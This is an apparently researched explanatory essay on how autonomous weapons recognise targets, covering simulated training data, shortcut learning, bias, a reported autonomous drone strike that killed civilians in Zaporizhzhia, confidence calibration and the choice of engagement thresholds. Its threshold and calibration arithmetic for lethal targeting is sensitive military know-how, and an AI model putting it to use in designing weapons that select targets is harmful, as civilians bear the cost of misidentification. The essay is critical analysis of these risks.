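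A detector that searches a whole scene can reject a crane lorry, and adding crane lorries to the simulator should help it do so. This may also help a little with other unfamiliar machines, because the network then has to learn features that distinguish launchers from cranes. But farms, building sites and relief agencies use many kinds of machines, and people modify them or load them in odd ways, so a designer who adds variety to the training set still won't know which object will cause the next mistake.

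### Shortcuts

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature unrelated to the objects, such as the snow under the launchers. Networks can easily learn shortcuts from simulated images because the same defects recur across them. In SAMPLE, every simulated vehicle stands on the same kind of evenly rough ground, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes noticeable differences between that ground and the real background.

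A shortcut can raise a civilian vehicle's score above the engagement threshold. Suppose half the vehicles in a simulated training set are launchers. The designer placed 95 percent of the launchers but only 5 percent of the civilian vehicles in open fields, because most civilian scenes are towns. In this training set, being in a field multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 95/5 = 19.

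Now the camera picks up a tractor pulling a long trailer. Its shape is three times as common among the civilian vehicles as among the launchers, so shape alone gives odds of 1/3. If the network treats the two clues as independent, the combined odds are

(1/3) × 19 ≈ 6.3,

which corresponds to a score of 6.3/(1 + 6.3) ≈ 0.86. That score is correct in the simulated world. In real farmland, where every vehicle stands in a field, the background carries no information, and the score should be 0.25 if launchers and civilian vehicles are equally common there. With a threshold of 0.80, the weapon attacks the tractor.

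The designer can remove this shortcut by placing both kinds of vehicle in both kinds of scenery. A shortcut based on some defect of the renderer is harder to find, because people may not notice the defect. A few real photographs may help so much partly because they lack the defect, so the network can't rely on it to classify them. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on real and on simulated images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features such as edges into objects. If so, a few real images may be enough to change how the network combines these features. They still regard the question as open.

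### Look-alikes

The French radar networks were worst at telling apart two Soviet tanks, the T-72 and the older T-62. They labelled 20.4 percent of the T-72 images as T-62s. When the team counted both as "main battle tank", overall accuracy rose from 87.9 to 92.1 percent. An army can merge two look-alikes this way if it intends to attack both, but not if one of them is civilian.

The ZIL-131, another of the ten types, is a Soviet military lorry, and the networks recognised about 84 percent of its images. Fire services have also used the ZIL-131, with the same cab, wheels and frame. If a target profile includes the lorry, improving the model may make an attack on the fire engine more likely, because the model recognises the chassis more reliably. The developer would have to make fire engines a separate class and train the network on the parts that differ, but the sensor may not pick those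 up.

Buildings are even more ambiguous. In Novyny.LIVE's *Російські дрони зі ШІ самі знаходять цілі*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on military technology, said that Russian drones searching for warehouses can recognise them by their appearance and by the lorries nearby, and then attack without an operator. A food-aid depot also has a large roof and lorries outside. If Beskrestnov is right about the method, the software has no obvious way to tell the depot from an army store.

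### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy, unlike weather or farm machinery, changes in response to the weapon. Soldiers hide or disguise their vehicles and set out decoys. A model's success can therefore make it less accurate, because the enemy learns what the model recognises.

Camouflage mainly causes missed targets, but training a network to detect camouflaged targets can also endanger civilians. If developers add many half-hidden launchers to the training set, the network may learn to associate the covering itself with launchers and give a higher score to a haystack under a tarpaulin. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* describes how people in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, have hung nets over hundreds of kilometres of road to stop drones and put plastic sheeting around propane tanks to make them harder to recognise. A network that associated netting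 with hidden military vehicles would give higher scores to civilian traffic there.

A successful decoy wastes the weapon and draws the explosion to the decoy's location, which may be close to people's homes. Developers can simulate known kinds of camouflage and decoy, but the training set will always lag behind an enemy who keeps trying new ones.

### What an image may not show

Better training data can at least partly fix all these failures, but it can't help when a lawful target and a protected person or object produce the same image. Suppose 100 armoured vehicles look identical to the sensor, and the crews of eight have just decided to surrender. The software has to give all 100 the same score, so it attacks either all of them, including the eight, or none. Adding correctly labelled examples of surrendering crews to the simulator doesn't solve this, because the images are still the same.

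Simulation can help with surrenders that are visible, because a designer can animate soldiers who drop their weapons and raise their hands. But whether a drone's camera picks up the gesture depends on distance. At a range of 200 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers about 231 metres from side to side, or about eight pixels per metre. An arm ten centimetres wide therefore takes up less than one pixel. At 50 metres it takes up about three, but a drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in under two seconds.

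Injury is similarly hard to recognise. A soldier who lies still may be wounded, asleep or aiming a rifle. Longer observation would sometimes settle it, but it would also give the soldier time to fire or leave. Civilian status often has no visible sign. A red cross marks an ambulance as protected, but radar barely registers paint, so the ambulance may look like an ordinary box-bodied lorry in a radar image.

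Outlook India also notes that a person's status can change before the weapon strikes. An image that justified an attack when the drone chose its target may no longer justify it on impact. Whatever the law requires when someone surrenders or is wounded, the software can't apply it if its sensor doesn't register the change.

### Bias

Engineers call it bias when software makes errors more often for one group than for another, whether the groups are people or kinds of protected object. Suppose a simulator contains European ambulances, which are white vans with bright stripes, and the weapon is used in a country where some ambulances are converted pickup trucks. The weapon might wrongly attack 1 percent of the vans and 15 percent of the pickups. If nine ambulances in ten are vans, the average error rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 percent. A test report that gives only this average would hide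 most of the danger to people who depend on the pickups.

Developers can reduce this kind of bias by simulating more pickups, and they can find it by testing each group separately. But they have to know the group exists, and free libraries of 3D models probably have fewer vehicles from poor countries than from rich ones. Similarly, if all the simulated civilians walk unaided, a network may score a man on crutches as someone carrying a rifle.

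*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, traces bias to society as well as to the development and use of the software. Equal error rates don't rule out bias, because the labels used to measure errors may be prejudiced. If analysts have labelled young men near a battlefield as fighters, the model learns to do the same, and a test that treats the analysts' labels as correct will count the result as accurate.

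*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars with the AI Now Institute, illustrates this with an invented case. Software watches four people load lorries and classifies them as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. Even if they are males of military age, that doesn't show they are soldiers. In the story, people still decide whether to strike. An autonomous weapon with the same category in its target profile would attack a male civilian because of his age and sex. Training it on more simulated images of young men would make it do so more reliably.

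### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Ukraine's state news agency had earlier reported two dead and nine injured.

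The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. It relies on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators, who concluded that no pilot had guided the drone. According to them, the operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, and near there its software was to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. If they are right, the weapon was fully autonomous, because no person picked the object it would attack.

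Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the evidence for this conclusion. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap Russian model. They carried cameras but had no antennas to communicate with an operator, and none of them was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so specialists could view the terrain images it used for navigation and examine code that, they said, showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

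The missing antennas are weak evidence by themselves, since a drone that follows a fixed route doesn't need an antenna either. The code is much stronger evidence, but outsiders know it only from the Ukrainian specialists' description. The Times reporters photographed modules in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Russia has not publicly confirmed the account. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, considered the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous attack. She called the strike the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone of this kind, though Rzeczpospolita reports her statement as conditional on the findings holding up.

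The reported facts suggest that the software recognized its target correctly, and the fault may lie instead in the target profile. The software was probably looking for propane tanks, and the station had them. Local officials told the Times that the drones had also aimed at fuel pumps and petrol stations, so the choice of propane tanks was probably deliberate. A recognition test would have counted a hit on the tanks as a success, and a higher engagement threshold would not have prevented the attack if the model was correctly confident. Fuel tanks at a petrol station in a city are civilian objects unless their military use makes them lawful targets, and nothing in the reports suggests that the software checked for such use or for people nearby.

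A second failure killed people who were not at the station. According to Rzeczpospolita, the drone couldn't get around a building in its path and hit the wall. This was a navigation failure, which can happen even when recognition is perfect. Simulated flights with more buildings might have reduced the risk, but they would also have made the drone better at reaching the propane tanks.

Very little is public about how the Russian developers trained the software. The most direct statement is from Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who said they had trained it "in virtual reality" to track particular objects. That fits with simulated training, but the press accounts quote no file or document that shows it. According to UNIAN's *Плохой знак*, Beskrestnov has said that Russia trains its neural network with the V2U, another drone that selects its own targets. That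 suggests real flights, and the developers may well have used both flights and simulation. The accounts don't include how many images the network learned from, whether any of them showed people beside a tank, or whether the drone had an engagement threshold at all. The strike is therefore evidence that an autonomous weapon can kill civilians while searching for exactly what its developers built it to detect, but not that the synthetic-to-real gap caused the deaths.

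## What does a confidence score mean, and how is it checked?

A neural network's answers scored 0.95 aren't necessarily right 95 percent of the time, so developers have to compare the scores with results on labelled images. The performance figures from the French and Dutch studies can't replace this check. Mean average precision, for example, uses the scores only to rank a detector's boxes, so halving every score wouldn't change it.

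### From internal scores to confidence

A classifier first computes an internal score for each class on its list. The score can be any number, and it rises as the network finds more of the features that it associates with the class. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the internal scores for *K* classes are *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the confidence in class *i* is

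*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)),

where exp(*z*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *z*. Suppose that a network gives an object 4 points as a launcher, 2 as a tank and 1 as a lorry. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. The confidence in "launcher" is therefore 54.6/64.7, or about 0.84, and this is the number that the weapon compares with its engagement threshold.

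*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that these numbers don't necessarily match how often the network is right, even though they look like probabilities in that none is negative and they add up to 1. In the paper's example, a network that decides whether an image contains a vehicle gave scores that were too close to 0 and 1.

Training can push scores towards these extremes. In the earlier calculation, a score of 0.90 was perfectly calibrated because 90 percent of the look-alike images that received it showed launchers. But a large network can learn its training images almost one by one, so that few mixed groups remain and the penalty keeps falling as each score approaches 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests that overconfidence can arise because a network that already classifies nearly all its training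 images correctly can reduce the penalty further by becoming more confident. Doubling the three internal scores above would raise the launcher's confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 without adding any information about the vehicle.

A developer can also miscalibrate the scores on purpose. With errors on non-targets penalized ten times as heavily, the same group of images got a score of 0.47, although 90 percent of them showed launchers.

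### Confidence about unfamiliar objects

Softmax uses only the differences between the internal scores. If the launcher, tank and lorry scores were −6, −8 and −9 instead of 4, 2 and 1, the confidence in "launcher" would still be 0.84. A network can therefore assign high confidence to "launcher" for a crane lorry in which it detects hardly any launcher features, as long as it detects even fewer features of a tank or an ordinary lorry. At best, 0.84 is the probability that the object is a launcher, assuming it is one of the three.

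*GIM* (2020) demonstrates this with a network trained on three groups of points. When the researchers added a fourth group, the network assigned it to one of the three with high confidence. It had learned the borders between the groups, and the area on one side of a border extends far beyond the training examples. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves a more general result for a common type of network. In almost any direction away from the training data, some inputs receive confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The proof doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

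*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such simple demonstrations are misleading about deep networks, because these networks filter images for the features that matter to their task. An unfamiliar object may contain few of those features and get a low confidence score. This probably happens often, but it is hard to rely on. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) describes networks trained on five of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, the American radar collection, and tested with the other types as unknowns. It warns that a method that detects one set of unknown vehicles well may do badly on another.

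Many detectors avoid the forced choice by scoring each class separately, so that all the scores can be low.

### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *p* between 0 and 1,

P(the model is right, given that its confidence is *p*) = *p*.

Few images get exactly the same score, so developers group the results into bins, such as all scores between 0.9 and 1. For each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

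The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin *b* holds *n*_b of the *N* results, then

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |share right in *b* − average confidence in *b*|.

Suppose that a model calls 1,000 objects "target". It makes 600 of these calls at a confidence of 0.95, and 90 percent of them are right. It makes the other 400 at 0.70, and 75 percent of them are right. Then

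ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.05.

Taking absolute values stops overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another. Without them, this model would look almost perfectly calibrated, because its average confidence is 0.85 and it is right 84 percent of the time.

The score is off by 0.05 in both bins, but for a weapon with a threshold of 0.90, only the error in the upper bin matters. The weapon attacks all 600 objects in that bin and makes 60 false engagements, twice as many as a score of 0.95 implies. In the lower bin, it would hold fire at 0.75 just as it does at 0.70. Checks should therefore start with the bins above the threshold. The share of correct calls in a bin also depends on the base rate, so it can change even if the model doesn't.

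An ECE of zero doesn't make a model useful. If the model gave all 1,000 calls a score of 0.84, its ECE would be zero, but no threshold could separate the good calls from the bad ones. The Brier score also takes this separation into account. With *y* = 1 for a correct call and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, it is the average squared difference between confidence and result:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

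A lower Brier score is better. The original model scores 0.1315 and the one that always answers 0.84 scores 0.1344, so the original does slightly better despite its worse calibration. Only 0.0025 of the original's score comes from miscalibration. The rest comes from the mixture of right and wrong calls within each bin, so you can't tell from the Brier score alone whether a model is calibrated.

### The snow hidden in the average

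Now suppose that 100 of the 600 calls at 0.95 come from scenes with snow.

| Calls at confidence 0.95 | Number | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100 | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| No snow | 500 | 488 | 12 | 97.6% |
| All | 600 | 540 | 60 | 90% |

The ECE is still 0.05, because the bin as a whole hasn't changed. But in snow, calls scored at 0.95 are correct only slightly more than half the time. With a threshold of 0.90, almost half of the weapon's engagements in snow would be false, compared with about one in 42 elsewhere. Snow scenes account for a sixth of all engagements and four fifths of the false ones.

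Even perfect calibration overall can hide such a group. If the model had been right in all 500 calls without snow and in 70 of the 100 with snow, it would have been right in 95 percent of the 600 calls, as the score implies. Three in ten attacks in snow would still have hit the wrong object. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a version of the reliability diagram that splits the results in each bin into the two groups whose accuracy differs most, to help find such groups. This requires access to the features of each image, which some models do not provide. Without them, people have to think of the right groups themselves.

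The groups should reflect conditions such as weather, time of day or region. Grouping by what the object really was doesn't work, because every "target" call on an ambulance is wrong, whatever its confidence score. Those errors belong in the false engagement rate for ambulances.

Studies of unarmed systems have found that image conditions can affect confidence scores and their calibration. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), a study of civilian satellite mapping, measured calibration separately for cloudy and clear areas and found several models overconfident under cloud. In *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Zhang and Su studied a detector that finds people in thermal images from drones, for uses such as search and rescue. They cut people out of images where they barely stood out from the background and pasted them into images with stronger contrast. The detector's confidence rose by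 0.15 on average, after correction for the effect of pasting itself. Moving people the other way lowered it by 0.11. Each person's pixels stayed the same, so the score evidently depends on the surroundings as well as the person, though the test used only a few dozen people in each direction.

### Temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on tasks with two classes. Concern about calibration in image recognition grew after a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues, which compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on images of 100 kinds of everyday object. The larger network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the small one. In further tests, deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated.

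Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every internal score by the same number *T* before softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (exp(*z*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*z*ₖ/*T*)).

Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest logarithmic penalty on labelled images kept out of training. A *T* above 1 lowers the confidence. With *T* = 2, the launcher's 0.84 becomes 0.63. For the 110-layer network, adjusting this one number reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

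Temperature scaling never changes which class scores highest, so a tractor labelled as a launcher keeps that label. If the software has only two classes, target and non-target, the ranking of objects by score doesn't change either. For example, if a tractor scores 0.95 and a real launcher 0.90, *T* = 2 lowers the scores to 0.81 and 0.75, and the tractor still passes any threshold that the launcher passes. Every threshold on the old scores has an equivalent on the new scores that produces the same attacks. Calibration makes the threshold easier to interpret, but the developer still has the same choices between false engagements and missed targets. With more than two classes the ranking can shift somewhat, but *T* contains no information about which objects the network has confused.

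A single number also can't correct errors in opposite directions. In the example with 1,000 calls, again with two classes, *T* = 1.34 lowers 0.95 to the correct 0.90, but it also lowers 0.70 to 0.65, although 75 percent of those calls are right. The ECE falls from 0.05 to about 0.04, while the underconfidence in that bin nearly doubles. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows that Platt scaling, a related method that fits two numbers, can leave a model miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a rising staircase from old scores to new ones, so it could correct both bins, but it needs enough labelled images for each step. Neither method can fix the snow example, because calls with and without snow have the same score and therefore get the same new one.

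In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Lee and Kim, of Pohang University of Science and Technology in South Korea, tested temperature scaling on three networks they had trained to identify military vehicles in radar images from MSTAR. The networks were classifiers, so they didn't have to find the vehicle first.

| Network | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
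|---|---|---|
| Small standard network | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Network with only convolutional layers | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The small network correctly classified every image in the set used to choose *T*. Because there were no mistakes in that set, the method produced *T* = 0.03, which multiplies the internal scores by more than 30 and makes the network even more confident. The network with only convolutional layers was nearly perfect on the images available beforehand but right on only 76 percent of the test images, so the developers had no warning of how overconfident it was. A developer who chooses *T* on easy simulated images could run into the same problem. The method can still be useful for radar, since an earlier comparison in the paper found it the most consistent of the standard methods on MSTAR.

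Before any correction, the small network had an average error of 0.011 but a gap of 0.66 in its worst bin. That bin can't have held more than about 55 of the 3,502 test images, or it alone would have raised the average above 0.011. A gap in so few images can be partly due to chance, but if they lay above the engagement threshold, they would be the images to examine.

Newer networks aren't always overconfident. According to Lane, later work by Minderer and colleagues found that recent models, especially those that don't use convolutions, are among the best calibrated. A developer therefore can't tell from a network's age or size whether it is overconfident or underconfident, and has to measure it.

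### Why detectors are harder to calibrate

A classifier gives one answer per image, which is right or wrong. A detector has to find the objects first, and it can misplace a box, draw two boxes around one object or miss an object.

Testers usually judge the position of a detector's box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. A common rule counts the box as correct if the result is at least 0.5, which is harsh on small objects. In Zhang and Su's example, a person fills a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If the detector's box is two pixels too far to one side and one too high, the overlap is 0.30 and the detection counts as wrong. The same shift on a box of 32 by 96 pixels gives an overlap of about 0.87. When Zhang and Su trained their detector to match its confidence to this rule, calibration got worse, with the error in low-contrast images rising from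 0.069 to 0.076. They got better results with a measure based on the distance between the boxes. Whether a detector's confidence appears accurate can therefore depend on what the tester counts as a hit.

Duplicate boxes cause a similar problem. If the software's clean-up step leaves two boxes around the same tank, one counts as correct and the other as a false alarm, although both are on a tank. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that such processing has a large effect on calibration. Testers should therefore check the final scores, which the weapon would use.

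Missed objects cause the most serious problem because they have no score, so they don't appear in any bin. For detectors, ECE usually compares average confidence with the share of predicted boxes that match a real object. A detector that finds only ten of 100 launchers, gives each a score of 1 and raises no false alarms has an ECE of zero.

When a detector marks no people in an area, it also hasn't measured the probability that nobody is there. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested whether the scores from two common detectors could be used as the probability that a region is empty. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.99, close to the worst possible value, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.54. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.002 for regions of one size, but the improvement largely disappeared for other sizes. A weapon's confidence score for a tank therefore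 doesn't estimate the chance that someone is standing next to the tank.

### Findings on current detectors

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) extended the ECE by grouping detections by position and size as well as score. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) used everyday photographs to test three detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. One of them, Grounding DINO, which TNO also used for military vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.18 for small objects and 0.52 for large ones. Its threshold had to be lowered to 0.13 to find half of the small objects, but only to 0.48 to find half of the large ones. If this also holds for military detectors, a single threshold is stricter for distant objects than for near ones, perhaps unintentionally.

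The confidence score also depends on the wording of the description. When Soon and Hsieh replaced a specific term such as "a dog" with "an object", the average confidence fell from 0.40 to 0.19 for the same objects in the same images. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) compared four such detectors on agricultural images and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.10 to 0.41, so a threshold of 0.4 does not mean the same thing for every model.

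Developers can try to build calibration into training or correct the scores afterwards. Correcting them afterwards has worked surprisingly well. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that the usual comparisons often measure accuracy and calibration on different sets of detections and neglect missed objects. Under a stricter comparison, correcting scores with isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR, a detector designed for good calibration, by more than seven percentage points. However, correcting the scores doesn't change the boxes the detector draws around objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that in the same team's tests on foggy street scenes, calibration improved but the detector still located objects less accurately.

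Most of this research tests detectors on images similar to those used to calibrate them, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that calibration often fails on different images. Even good calibration doesn't determine how many targets the software will miss. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) makes this point about fire alarms, so it studies how to choose the threshold rather than adjusting the scores.

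## How is the engagement threshold chosen?

The engagement threshold depends on how much worse a false engagement is than a missed target. People have to judge this even if the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. They can assign a number to the harm of each error and calculate the threshold from those numbers. Or they can cap the share of non-targets that the weapon may attack, and accept however many missed targets result.

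### Weighing the two errors

Let *p* be the probability that an object is an intended target. A correct attack is worth *B*, a false engagement costs *C*, and holding fire counts as zero. An attack then gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it beats holding fire only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If *C* equals *B*, the threshold is 0.5, so the weapon may attack anything that is more likely than not to be a target. If a false engagement is 99 times as bad as a correct engagement is good (*C* = 99*B*), the threshold is 0.99.

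Assigning a value of zero to holding fire ignores the harm a surviving launcher might do. If that harm is *M*, the threshold falls to *C*/(*B* + *M* + *C*). With *C* = 99*B* and *M* = 10*B*, it drops from 0.99 to 0.90, so a commander who fears the launcher more will accept more doubt about what the weapon is attacking.

*C* also depends on what the object is if it isn't a target. Suppose the software assigns a 99.5 percent probability to an object being a launcher. If the only alternative is an abandoned lorry, with *C* equal to 50*B*, the expected loss is 0.25*B* and the rule allows the attack. If the alternative is a full bus, with *C* equal to 1,000*B*, the expected loss is 5*B* and the weapon should hold fire. A single threshold can't distinguish these cases, so the software would need a separate, reliable score for buses.

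Developers may already have accounted for the harm of attacking a non-target by penalising errors on non-targets more heavily during training. If they weighted those errors 99 times as heavily and then applied a threshold of 0.99 to the resulting scores, they would count the harm twice, and the weapon would attack only when the true probability that the object was a target was above about 0.9999. They may want a standard that strict, but they should know that the weight and the threshold combine to produce it.

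### Capping false engagements

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out an alternative in 1933 that requires no value for *B* or *C*. Someone sets the largest acceptable false engagement rate, say 1 percent of non-targets, and the developer looks for the rule that misses the fewest targets within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule is to divide the probability of the sensor data if the object is a target by their probability if it is not, and to attack when the ratio is high enough. For a calibrated model with two classes, a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on this ratio.

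To cap false positives at 1 percent, for example, the developer runs the model on 1,000 test objects that are not targets, sorts their scores, and sets the threshold at the eleventh highest, so that ten objects score above it. With this cap, the software misses the share of real targets that don't score above the threshold.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of targets that pass each possible threshold (vertical axis) against the share of other objects that pass it (horizontal axis). In the invented example with 100 targets and 100 other vehicles, the threshold of 0.95 is the point (1%, 55%), 0.80 is (6%, 80%) and 0.50 is (20%, 95%). Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right along the curve. A model that guesses at random produces a diagonal line, and a better model's curve bends further towards the top left corner.

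To apply a cap, the developer draws a vertical line at the permitted rate and reads off the height where it meets the curve. The cost rule uses the curve's steepness. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 25 correct attacks and five false ones, which is worth it only if *C* is less than 5*B*. Engineers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but two models with the same area can differ greatly near the left edge, where a weapon would operate.

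The two methods can disagree about whether to use the weapon. At a threshold of 0.95, the 55 correct attacks are worth 55*B*. If *C* = 99*B*, the single false engagement outweighs them, and the lower thresholds do even worse. The cost rule would therefore rule out using this weapon unless a higher threshold did better, while a cap of 1 percent would allow it.

### How many of the objects are targets?

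Even with a cap of 1 percent, the number of false engagements depends on how many objects other than targets the weapons meet. Suppose the weapons meet 1,000 objects, and 90 percent of targets and 1 percent of other objects pass the threshold.

| | 50 targets, 950 other objects | 5 targets, 995 other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked | 45 | 4.5 |
| Other objects attacked | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| Share of attacks that are correct | 83% | 31% |

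The two columns have the same model, threshold and ROC curve, and differ only in the base rate, the share of objects that are targets. For 99 percent of attacks to be correct, the software could mistake no more than about one in 2,100 non-targets for targets in the left column, and one in 22,000 in the right.

The base rate can fall during a single operation. As weapons destroy launchers or the launchers drive away, conditions approach those in the right-hand column. A threshold that was acceptable on the first day can then produce mostly false engagements.

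The same arithmetic applies to the scores themselves. Developers often train and calibrate on a balanced synthetic set, in which half the objects are targets. A score of 0.95 there means odds of 19 to 1. If only one object in a hundred is a target where the weapon operates, the odds before looking are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are

19 × 1/99 ≈ 0.19,

which is a probability of 0.19/1.19, or about 16 percent. To be 99 percent sure, the weapon would need a score of about 0.9999 on the balanced scale. All this assumes that the targets and other objects look just as they did in the synthetic set.

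Developers can easily correct the scores if they know the base rate. But an army that sends a weapon to search for launchers usually doesn't know how many are there, so a cautious planner would assume there are few.

The United States has used this reasoning to choose where to place a weapon. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that lay on the deep seabed, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thinks the risk of a wrong attack was extremely low. There were no civilian objects under water, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Because almost everything that could trigger the mine was a target, it could be used with a recognition error rate that would be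 disastrous for a weapon used over a town.

### Small error rates and many encounters

If a weapon wrongly attacks a share α of the non-targets it meets, and the errors are independent, its chance of at least one false engagement in *n* encounters is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α at one in 1,000, a weapon that passes 200 vehicles in an area with no targets left has an 18 percent chance of attacking one of them. If an army sends 500 such weapons, each of which can attack only once, about 90 will attack a vehicle that is not a target. The errors may also cluster, because weapons that run the same model tend to make the same mistake, so several could attack the same bus depot.

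This problem helped to end the American programme for the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a loitering munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to Work, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or flight time grew. On a longer search, the munition encounters more objects it could attack by mistake, and the launcher may leave before the search ends.

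Software that only recommends targets can have the same effect. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day. If 1 percent of each list were wrong, the people would make one mistake a year and the system about 180.

### Why ten frames are not ten witnesses

Requiring several video frames to agree seems to be an easy way to reduce errors. If a non-target passes the threshold in 10 percent of frames and the frames are independent, its chance of passing five times in a row is one in 100,000.

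Errors in successive frames aren't independent. Suppose 8 percent of the other vehicles look so much like launchers that they pass the threshold in 95 percent of frames, while the rest pass in about 2.6 percent. The average for a single frame is still 10 percent. Requiring five passes in a row removes nearly all the random errors, but the look-alikes still pass about three times in four, so roughly 6 percent of all the other vehicles pass.

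For an average of scores, *n* frames with a correlation of ρ between them are worth only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, a full second of video at 25 frames is worth about 1.2 frames, and an hour would be worth barely more. To get new evidence, the weapon has to change something, such as its viewing angle or its sensor.

An enemy can also influence which frames the weapon gets. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a loitering munition that correctly loses permission to attack because smoke and jamming have degraded its data. The picture then clears briefly. If the software restores permission as soon as one value crosses its threshold, an enemy can affect when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Oktenli proposes removing permission immediately but restoring it only after the evidence has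 stayed good for some time, or after a second source or an operator has confirmed it. Engineers use such a gap between the switching-off and switching-on points, called hysteresis, to keep thermostats from rapidly turning on and off.

An enemy could then avoid attack by jamming continuously. Oktenli answers that a weapon without permission to attack can still navigate, track an object or relay data, and that letting it fire on poor evidence doesn't defeat the jamming. This is convincing where civilians are nearby, but a ship under missile attack may not have time to wait for better data.

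### Holding fire or asking a person

A weapon that can abstain uses two confidence thresholds. It attacks above the upper one, moves on below the lower one, and refers cases in between to a person. Under a related rule in the US directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must break it off or get further input from an operator (published with comments by CNAS, an American research institute, 2023).

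The cost rule can be extended to show when asking is worthwhile. Suppose that the person approves every real target but wrongly approves a share *e* of non-targets, and that a share *r* of the targets escapes during the delay. The average value of asking is then

*p*(1 − *r*)*B* − (1 − *p*)*eC*.

With *C* = 99*B*, *r* = 0.1 and a person who never errs, the weapon should attack without asking only when its confidence is above about 0.999, compared with 0.99 when nobody is available. It should refer everything below that, as long as the person has time. If the person wrongly approves one non-target in ten, asking is better than holding fire only above 0.92, and this threshold rises to 0.98 if they wrongly approve half. A referral therefore protects civilians only to the extent that the person catches the software's mistakes.

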